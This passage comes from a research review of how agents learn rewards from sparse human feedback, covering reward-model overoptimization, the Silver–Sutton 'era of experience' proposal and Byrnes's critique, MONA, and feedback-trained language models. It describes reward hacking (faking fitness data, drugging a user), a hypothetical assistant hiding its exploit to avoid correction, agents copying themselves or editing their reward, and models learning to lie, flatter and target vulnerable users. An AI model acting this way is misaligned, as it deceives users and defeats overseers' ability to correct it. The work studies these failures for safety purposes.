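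Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". A robot should interpret instructions in a similar way. "Charge yourself before dinner" shows that the owner wants the robot charged, but if she never imagined a vase in the way, it is no evidence that she would accept a broken one.

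"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer expects only dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward that favors reaching the target and traveling on dirt rather than grass. The robot then runs on a map where 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and had only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

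The robot sampled several plausible reward functions and planned for the worst of them. If it had maximized its average estimate of the reward, its uncertainty would have made no difference. Planning for the worst case would protect a far-away vase about which the robot has no evidence, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also keep the robot away from a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

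### What a question is worth

Suppose again that the penalty is 10 for breaking the vase if the owner cares about it and 2 for taking the detour, and that there is an even chance she cares. She replaces each broken vase with a similar one, so the robot faces the same choice on every trip. Always driving straight through has an expected penalty of 5 a trip, and always detouring has a penalty of 2. If the robot asks her once and gets a true answer, it needs to detour only if she cares, so its expected penalty falls to 1 a trip.

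The question is therefore worth up to one unit for each remaining trip. With 20 trips to go, the robot should ask if interrupting her costs less than 20, but before its last trip it should ask only if the cost is less than 1. The value of an answer also depends on the odds:

| Probability that she cares | Cost per trip of driving straight | Cost per trip of detouring | Cost per trip after asking | Value of the answer per trip |
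|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The answer is most useful at 20%, where the two routes look equally good, even though the robot is less certain about her wishes at 50%. A robot that always asked about whatever it was least sure of would therefore waste some questions. This may partly explain why, when Christiano and colleagues chose the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, the results in some tasks were worse than when they chose clips at random.

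Mistaken answers also make a question less valuable. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, a question asked at even odds is worth 0.5 per trip instead of 1, because there is still a 10% chance that she cares after she has said she doesn't.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study the general form of this problem. At each step, their agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward for a fixed query cost. It earns the reward whether or not it sees it, and tries to maximize total reward minus total query costs. They assume that the answer arrives immediately and that the agent can ask only about its current action.

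The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions whose average rewards are fixed but unknown. Regret is how much the agent loses compared with always taking the best action and never asking to see a reward. Over n steps, the worst-case regret grows as n^(1/2) if the agent sees every reward automatically and as n^(2/3) if it is penalized each time it asks to see one. For a million steps, that is roughly 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The difference arises because telling two nearly equal actions apart takes many observations. An agent that sees every reward loses little during those observations, since either action is almost as good as the other, but an agent that has to ask also incurs the full penalty for each one.

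The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't ask learns nothing, so it faces the same decision at the next step with less time left to benefit from the answer. Deciding when to stop is much harder. One answer rarely changes which action looks best, so an agent that considers only its next question tends to stop too early. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many answers it would take to change the agent's choice, then comparing the total penalty for asking with the expected loss from stopping now. This rule did not beat the best alternatives in their bandit tests, but its performance held up better across different query penalties.

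An agent that knows how its environment works can avoid pointless questions. If every route to a robot's dock crosses the hallway, the robot gains nothing by asking whether its owner likes having it there. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a path that forks only near its end, where the agent should ask about rewards only at the fork. The robot can learn the layout without asking anyone, and Krueger and colleagues note that it is sometimes best to do this before asking about rewards.

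### Rewards that the agent doesn't see

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty. Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced a broader model in 2024, the monitored Markov decision process (a Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards). *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two linked processes. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, which the agent's actions may affect. The model assumes that the monitor is truthful, so the agent sees either the real reward or a blank.

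The agent's goal includes the rewards it doesn't see. If the robot breaks a vase while the owner is out, that counts against it just as much as if she had been watching. If its designers had treated each unseen reward as zero, the robot could have learned that breaking things carries no penalty when nobody is home.

Hidden rewards differ from sparse rewards, which are mostly zero but always visible to the agent. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can press a button to turn on a monitor, and loses reward for as long as the monitor stays on. The best policy is to walk to the goal with the monitor off, because the agent earns the reward there even without seeing it. This makes sense once the agent has learned the rewards correctly, but if it has learned them wrongly, it can't find out while the monitor is off.

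Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem solvable if the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances. If one reward is never visible, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy. In that case, they aim for the policy that would be best if each invisible reward had its lowest possible value. In their example, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts, it stops going left and takes the gold.

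If the agent became pessimistic too soon, it would miss rewards that are hard, but not impossible, to observe. The algorithm therefore includes a separate exploration process that looks for unseen rewards. The number of steps it needs to get close to the best worst-case policy provably grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even when some rewards can never be observed. It also learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than 48 test problems.

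These methods keep a separate estimate for each state and action, which isn't practical in a real house. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that a reward model has limited use if the agent must first observe the reward for every action in every state. It calls a problem in which no reward is ever visible "hopeless". A more immediate problem for the robot is that the agent has to try going left several times before it gives up on seeing the result, and the owner would not want the robot to learn about her vases this way.

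### Asking before an irreversible act

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't undo its choice can't learn which is which by trial and error. Most theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody resets it.

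Their agent can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. It never sees a reward. The guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalization, which says that an action the mentor considers right in one state is almost as good in a similar state:

| μ(s, mentor's action for s) − μ(s, mentor's action for s′) | ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and L is a constant. The agent chooses each action as follows:

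1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as:

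T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Here n is the number of measurements that describe a state. The exponent is less than 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero and its average performance approaches the mentor's. Its total chance of causing a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided also goes to zero. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), notes that previous guarantees covered only the average chance per step. Even an average chance of one in 10,000 means about 100 expected catastrophes in a million steps.

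The robot needs far more help than its owner is likely to give. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if one measurement described each state, and about 534,000 if ten did. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak when states have many measurements, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent examples in advance would help a lot, since it would no longer have to learn everything from its mentor.

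The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. A hallway with a vase may look almost the same on camera as one without, but the measure has to rate them as very different. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the agent may do no better than the mentor.

### Getting more from each judgment

A comparison shows which clip the owner prefers but not why. She may have disliked the broken vase, the noise, or how close the robot came to the sofa. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted smaller classes, but a standard preference model could just as well learn that the student prefers universities whose names come earlier in the alphabet.

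Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to generate reasons for choosing each option, then group the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. These replace the 4,096 numbers that would otherwise describe an option. After each choice, the program shows the person a written description of what it has inferred, which the person can correct. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the named dimensions led to better predictions of choices that the model had not seen, and people's corrections improved the predictions further. This is good evidence that a few words can add to what a choice reveals, though the researchers did not train an agent to act on the predictions.

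Comparing clips has another drawback. A household robot has to break a vase before it can show its owner a clip of a broken one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by asking about imagined outcomes. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a list of measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include how many people are critically ill and how strict the lockdown is. The program then makes up pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, asks which is better, and works out how much weight each feature should get.

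Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. It needed about as few labels as a method that used real trajectories, and it produced better reward functions than asking a language model to write one. Even with an extremely detailed description of the goal, a language model often wrote a reward function no better than the one it wrote without a description. But the labels in these tests came from a known reward function or a language model, so the researchers have yet to show that people can provide such labels reliably.

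Both methods rely on a language model to list what might matter, and so does the robot arm of Merker and colleagues, which asks about features its teacher may have neglected. A good list lets these systems learn much more from each judgment. But if the list omits something the owner cares about, they may attribute her answers to the wrong feature.

### Optimizing a reward model too hard

A reward model fitted to few judgments will be wrong on some inputs, and an agent that optimizes it strongly will tend to find them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

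Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons, optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

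They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R closely follows these formulas:

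Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With a higher α, the initial improvement is faster, and with a higher β, the proxy's errors do more damage. For example, when α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at d = 4, even though the proxy's own score keeps rising.

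Ordinary random noise in the proxy wouldn't explain why the answers get worse. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers would bring less improvement than expected but would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise has some other distribution or that another mechanism is involved, such as unusual answers on which the proxy fails.

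With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. This threshold is hard to compare with the 700 comparisons that were enough for the simulated robots in 2017, because the true rewards in those tasks were simple functions of position and speed, and people kept supplying new comparisons as the robots improved. What a model has already learned from human text may also affect how many comparisons it needs.

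Language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for a tendency to favor long answers did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

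Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits useful optimization. In their mathematical model, the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove an upper limit on the improvement that any policy can achieve:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

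Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds about log(pM), further optimization can't be expected to help and may do harm. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't really distinguish the two for that proxy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. No people supplied labels, and the researchers chose among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

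The mathematical model also leaves out the main advantage of a reward model, because it assumes that a judgment of one answer gives no information about the quality of others. If the owner's wishes depend on only a few known features, a few judgments could achieve more than the formula implies. On the other hand, the model assumes that quality is normally distributed, which makes disasters extremely rare. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Henrik Marklund and others in which an agent that optimizes over a large range of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

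Designers can reduce overoptimization by averaging several reward models, relying on the more pessimistic ones, or stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing the policy for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence from the original.

If the robot's owner used her twenty messages to make comparisons, log M would be about 3. By this rough measure, picking the best of about 50 attempts would already reach the limit of what her judgments could support. Reinforcement learning usually changes a policy much more than that, so a robot that trains for a million steps would need new judgments from her as its behavior changes.

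## Rewards built from measurements and users' reactions

A robot's owner could judge its behavior less often if something else scored it between judgments. Silver and Sutton propose using the many measurements available in the world as rewards, such as exam results, energy consumption, profit and carbon dioxide levels. An agent that maximized only one of these would be hard to use for anything else, so they sketch a reward function that users can redirect.

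In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. If she asks for help with Spanish, it might return her exam results. She occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and her reports are used to retune the network.

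The measurements can also include people's reports, as long as they describe what actually happened. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can tell a baking assistant whether it was tasty.

### Two levels of optimization

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme in words and call it bi-level optimization. In its simplest form, the reward would be a weighted sum of measurements m₁ to mₙ:

reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

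Two searches then run at different speeds:

Lower level: π(w) = the policy with the highest expected return under the weights w

Upper level: w* = the weights for which the user is most satisfied with π(w)

The agent runs the lower search at every step without human help, but the upper search advances only when the user gives a rating. If the household robot's owner used her twenty messages as ratings, the robot would take about 50,000 steps between ratings. Twenty ratings might be enough to set three weights that add up to 1, since choosing two of them determines the third. They would be far too few to train a large network from scratch, so the network would need a good prior, perhaps from human text.

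In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another view of the scheme, in which human feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the agent builds a second reward out of measurements to help it earn the first. The agent then pursues good ratings, so it has a reason to get them in any way it can. In the two-level version, the agent pursues steps and sleep, and the user's ratings only change the weights, so it might have a reason to stop her from changing them.

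Silver and Sutton's safety case depends on the upper level. An agent told to make paperclips would not have to use up the Earth's resources, because signs of human concern would change its reward function first. People already manage each other this way, as when a company rewrites a bonus scheme after catching its sales staff gaming it. Silver and Sutton accept that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect the physical world to slow AI progress, since, for example, a drug designed with AI still has to go through time-consuming trials.

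### When every measurement has an exploit

In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes ways an agent could cheat to earn these rewards. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for sleep could drug the user. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Byrnes thinks adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could force the user to give good ratings or find some flaw in how the system measures them.

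Byrnes objects mainly to the upper level. He imagines a user with a "good" button and a "bad" button, and a small learning system that uses her presses to set weights on 100 measurements. If every setting of the weights produces a dangerous agent, no method of choosing among them will produce a safe one. Byrnes calls the possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit", though he admits that he may have misread a brief proposal.

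A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a health assistant earns reward for three measurements, scaled so that honest coaching scores 1 on each. Every measurement also has an exploit that scores 4 on it and nothing on the others:

| What the assistant does | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attaches her tracker to a paint shaker | 4 | 0 | 0 |
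| Drugs her at night | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Slips her a medicine that slows the heart | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The weights add up to 1, so honest coaching always scores 1. Each exploit scores four times the weight on its measurement. At least one of the three weights must be 1/3 or more, so the assistant can always beat honest coaching by using that measurement's exploit, which scores at least 4/3.

Retuning can make this worse. Suppose the weights start equal and the assistant chooses the paint shaker. The user complains, and the upper level cuts the weight on steps to 0.2 and raises the other two to 0.4, so drugging her now scores 1.6.

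A signal that the exploits can't raise would solve the problem. Suppose the user reports each week whether she finds the stairs easier, and this report scores 1 after honest coaching and 0 after any of the exploits. If the report has weight v and the three measurements share the rest equally, each exploit scores 4(1 − v)/3. Honest coaching scores 1 in total, so it wins when v is more than 1/4. But if the assistant can also score 4 on the report by threatening her, there are four exploitable signals, and honest coaching can at best tie, whatever the weights.

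The example also depends on the reward being a weighted sum. If a network instead returned the lowest of the three measurements, each exploit alone would score 0, but using all three at once would score 4. Capping every measurement at 1 would remove that advantage, but the assistant would then have no reason to prefer coaching to cheating. Using five equally weighted measurements would also help, by reducing each exploit's score to 0.8, but a paint shaker could produce more than four times the normal number of steps, which would raise that exploit's score again.

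Byrnes offers to find the flaw in any reward function of this kind that someone writes down. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't prove that every such function is exploitable, or show whether a particular agent would find the flaw too. The example suggests that a good answer to him would need a signal that differs between helping and cheating, and that the agent can't influence.

Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had studied this requirement in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, and the agent sees only the observed one. The two differ in corrupt states, such as when the tracker is on the paint shaker. If the corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well, because every policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst policy's.

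They get better results when the agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. If more than 2q states provide reports on the kitchen, most of those reports must be true, so the agent can believe the majority. With one corrupt state, for example, three reports are enough. An owner who checks camera footage from her office provides a report of this kind, because the robot can't easily reach her there. The guarantee fails if the agent can corrupt more sources than the designers allowed for.

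They also propose an agent that picks at random among high-scoring states instead of always going to the highest-scoring one. If 100 states score well and five of them are corrupt, it ends up in a corrupt one 5% of the time. An agent that maximizes its score goes to a corrupt state whenever that state has the highest score.

### Correcting an agent that plans ahead

Byrnes agrees that trial and error works now. Developers train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward function if they don't like the result. He expects this to keep working for quite a while and to make its users a lot of money. He thinks it will then fail suddenly, once agents plan well enough to treat correction as another obstacle to get around.

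Suppose the health assistant's exploit gives it a reward of 4/3 a day, and honest coaching gives it 1. If it cheats openly, the user notices after three days, and the developers change the reward function so that honest coaching becomes the best option. Over 30 days, the assistant would get 30 by coaching honestly throughout, 31 (4 + 27) by cheating openly, and 37 by hiding the exploit, if hiding it reduces the reward by 0.1 a day. An assistant that planned one day ahead would cheat openly and get caught, while one that planned a month ahead would hide the exploit, so the user would not notice anything to complain about.

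Goal misgeneralisation adds to the difficulty. An agent uses its value function to choose between plans, and the reward function can correct that choice only after the agent has acted. This is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

Sutton questions whether people should presume such hostility. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asks "are these AIs threatening us? They don't even exist yet", and suggests that people may be projecting their fear of outsiders onto machines. Byrnes answers that throughout the essay Sutton himself reasons about AIs that don't exist yet. That seems right, and Sutton's question doesn't address how the reward function would work. Silver comes closer to addressing the objection in a podcast interview. He expects that an agent with human well-being as its overall goal would adapt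 as soon as its paperclips caused distress, but adds "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

Readers of Byrnes's post made better arguments for optimism. One, sketching a reply on Silver's behalf, suggests that developers will have time to work on the problem before AIs can do anything catastrophic, so the proposal would be a first attempt at an ordinary engineering problem. This argument depends on failures appearing while people can still fix them, which Byrnes doubts. He also says that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution, although he guesses that it does.

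Another commenter argues that reward hacking would also limit an agent's abilities. An AI rewarded for writing impressive research papers would learn to write papers that were impressive but wrong, and progress would stall until developers found a real fix. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, became superhuman at games whose rules leave almost nothing to exploit, which is true of few real-world tasks.

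Byrnes replies that people could give the agent a reward button and press it only when they are sure they won't regret it. Someone who wants an AI to earn a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank and the lawyers have checked where it came from. This takes little human feedback, perhaps one press per project, and would make a capable agent profitable. The method would stop working once the agent could seize the button. Byrnes also thinks it would fail for AI safety research, because people in that field have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct, and the agent would learn to produce whatever convinces them.

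His reply weakens the hope that developers will be forced to solve the problem early. But the button works only for tasks where people can eventually tell whether the agent succeeded, so the commenter's argument is still somewhat persuasive for tasks where they can't.

### Approving one step at a time

If long-term planning gives the agent a reason to hide, developers could train it to plan less. Google DeepMind researchers developed a method of this kind called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper. An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximize all its later rewards. An agent trained with MONA maximizes only:

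reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer can approve a step because it seems likely to help later. The reward for that step doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards, so the agent has no reason to set up a trick in one step that would raise its reward in another. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training can teach it to write weak tests that its program will pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on how the program does on them, so the model has no reason to make them weak.

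Approving every step requires a lot of human judgment. If the household robot's owner spent five seconds approving each of its million steps, she would need about 58 days nonstop to oversee less than 12 days of activity. Her twenty messages could cover the fortnight only if each step contained 50,000 movements, enough for the robot to carry out a trick within a single step. A reward model could learn from a sample of her approvals and score the rest, but the robot might then find that model's errors.

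MONA also gives up some of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain, because an overseer who can't see the point of Move 37 won't approve it. Byrnes observes that Silver and Sutton treat effective strategies beyond human understanding as a benefit, while their colleagues at DeepMind treat what he thinks are the same strategies as a danger. He considers MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that really capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

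### What a reaction reveals

All these schemes use people's responses somewhere, so it matters what a response is evidence of. Suppose the owner thanks the robot 80% of the time when it has served her well and 20% of the time when it hasn't. Starting from even odds, a thank-you makes it 80% likely that the robot served her well. Now suppose the robot starts paying her compliments, and she thanks it 80% of the time whether or not it has served her well. A thank-you then no longer changes the odds.

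If a robot is rewarded for being thanked, it can earn more reward by complimenting users so that they thank it. It has no such incentive if it treats thanks only as evidence of what users want and understands that compliments prompt thanks. The second design is therefore much safer, but someone has to give the robot a correct model of what causes users' reactions.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) works out what a learner can do with reactions whose meaning it doesn't know. One example is a smart speaker whose user has her own ways of showing pleasure and annoyance. In each round, the learner sees a situation x and takes an action a. A hidden reward r is 1 if the action served the person well and 0 if it didn't. The learner never sees r, only a reaction y, such as a gesture or a recording of brain activity.

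Their main assumption is that the reaction depends only on whether the person was well served. Once r is fixed, the situation and the action make no further difference to y. The learner then looks for two things together: a policy π, and a decoder ψ that turns each reaction into a score between 0 and 1. It can't just maximize the decoded score, because a decoder that called every reaction good would win. Instead, it maximizes the policy's decoded score minus the decoded score of acting at random. Under the assumption, this difference equals:

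[V(π) − V(random)] × [average ψ when r = 1 − average ψ when r = 0]

Here V is the true share of rounds in which a policy serves the person well. The second bracket is the same for every policy, so the decoder's mistakes don't favor one policy over another.

A backwards decoder combined with the worst possible policy can also score well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. This resembles the case of the owner who secretly wants her vase broken. Xie and colleagues exclude it by assuming that random actions are usually wrong. If random actions are right 10% of the time, a perfect policy with a correct decoder scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong, with a backwards decoder, scores (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. If there are only two actions and exactly one is right each time, random choice is right half the time and the two solutions tie.

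They tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed which it was. It then saw a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a handwritten 0 if it was wrong, without knowing what either picture meant. After 60,000 examples, it classified 82% of digits correctly. A learner that saw the true reward for each guess reached 86%, and one that saw all the right answers reached 91%.

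This result is encouraging for learning with little human feedback, because nobody had to explain the reactions. But manipulation violates the main assumption. Suppose honest help serves the owner well 80% of the time, and she smiles exactly when it does. A compliment makes her smile every time but doesn't serve her at all. A decoder that has learned to treat smiles as success gives honest help an average reward of 0.8 and compliments a reward of 1, so the learner switches to compliments.

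Later work relaxes the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows the reaction to depend on the action as well as the hidden reward. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) deals with multi-step tasks and with people who react differently to the same outcome. Such a learner could in principle discover that smiles after compliments mean less than other smiles. But if the owner smiles at every compliment, her smiles don't show whether a compliment did her any good, and the learner would need other evidence.

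### Models trained on users' approval

One of Byrnes's commenters doubted that an agent would learn to force people to approve of it, since early attempts would fail and earn bad ratings. The commenter suggested that it could instead exploit its reward by doing what people think is good rather than what is actually good. Experiments with language models have produced similar behavior.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, usually for one or two turns, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The next round used the updated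 model.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking travel with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | Leading the user to take it and enjoy it | To leave out the dangers |
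| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. At first, every simulated user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy test with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest gave good ratings for sound advice. The model learned to recognize the 2% from their descriptions and behaved harmfully only toward them. Treating the two groups differently earns more reward than treating everyone the same way, so training favors it even when the vulnerable group is tiny.

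Their attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, after this filtering the model learned to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage users from making them, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

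No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues say their setup for the risky advice was unrealistic. Their result for the 2% of users is more persuasive because it needs only a few users to reward bad answers. It also shows a limit of MONA. Flattery that works within one message requires no long-term planning, so a short horizon won't prevent it if the person giving approval can be flattered.

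Silver and Sutton could reply that these models optimized approval directly, whereas in the two-level scheme approval only sets the weights on measurements. With only three weights, the upper level can't learn to treat each gullible user differently. But the paint shaker defeats a reward that simple, and a network flexible enough to recognize the cheating might also be able to learn which users are easy to please.

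OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

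According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had found the new model slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial had rated it well, and withdrew the update after the complaints. This partly supports Silver and Sutton, because people noticed the error and the company corrected it quickly. But the ratings that would serve as their upper level had favored the flattering model. OpenAI corrected the error because people complained in their own words, and the model had no way to hide its flattery from them.

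### Follow-up messages and edits

Those complaints contained more information than a thumbs-down, and a user's next message often does too. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on such messages without turning them into ratings. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only yes or no. The method works as follows:

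1. The program shows the same model the original question together with the user's follow-up message.
2. For each word of the original answer, it compares how probable the word is with and without the follow-up:

   A = log [ P(word | question, follow-up) / P(word | question) ]

3. Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely.

Here the words after "YES" become less probable once the model has seen the objection, so it learns to leave them out. (Models actually work with tokens, which may be parts of words.)

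Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, from which they extracted about 50,000 follow-ups. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark of general helpfulness. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. The researchers also prove that, under idealized assumptions about users and models, the method maximizes the reward function of the person in the conversation.

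This comes close to treating a reaction as evidence, because the model has to work out what the user's message implies about its answer. The method is probably still vulnerable to flattery, because a user's delighted reply to a compliment could make the compliment look like a good choice in hindsight.

Follow-up messages may also be less useful for harder tasks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried other ways of training on what users said in them. The training improved answers to short questions written for a benchmark, but not to longer and more complex ones.

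Edits take users more effort than a thumbs-up and are harder for a model to win through charm. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a code completion model at the Chinese company Tencent. The model suggests a piece of code, and the programmer accepts it, changes it or writes something else. When she moves to another part of the file, the system records the code she left where the suggestion appeared. A second language model trims this code to a suitable length, and automatic checks remove errors and passwords. The completion model then learns to produce the finished code straight away.

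More than 10,000 programmers used the product each day, making an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set contained only 50,000 examples. Programmers did not have to rate anything. Over five months of improvements to the system, the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The acceptance rate among programmers outside the company also rose, from 25.0% to 37.6%.

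The programmers needed the code to work, so they had a reason to get it right. The model also learns to imitate their finished code instead of earning a reward for their approval, so the training gives it no direct reason to influence them. Even so, a programmer in a hurry may accept a suggestion that is just good enough, and the system will record it as the right answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some edits are temporary, such as quick hacks, and that they need a better way to recognize these compromises. They also say the method suits work with a correct answer, and they have not yet extended it to tasks where the aim is to satisfy someone.

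## Curiosity, empowerment and other built-in motives

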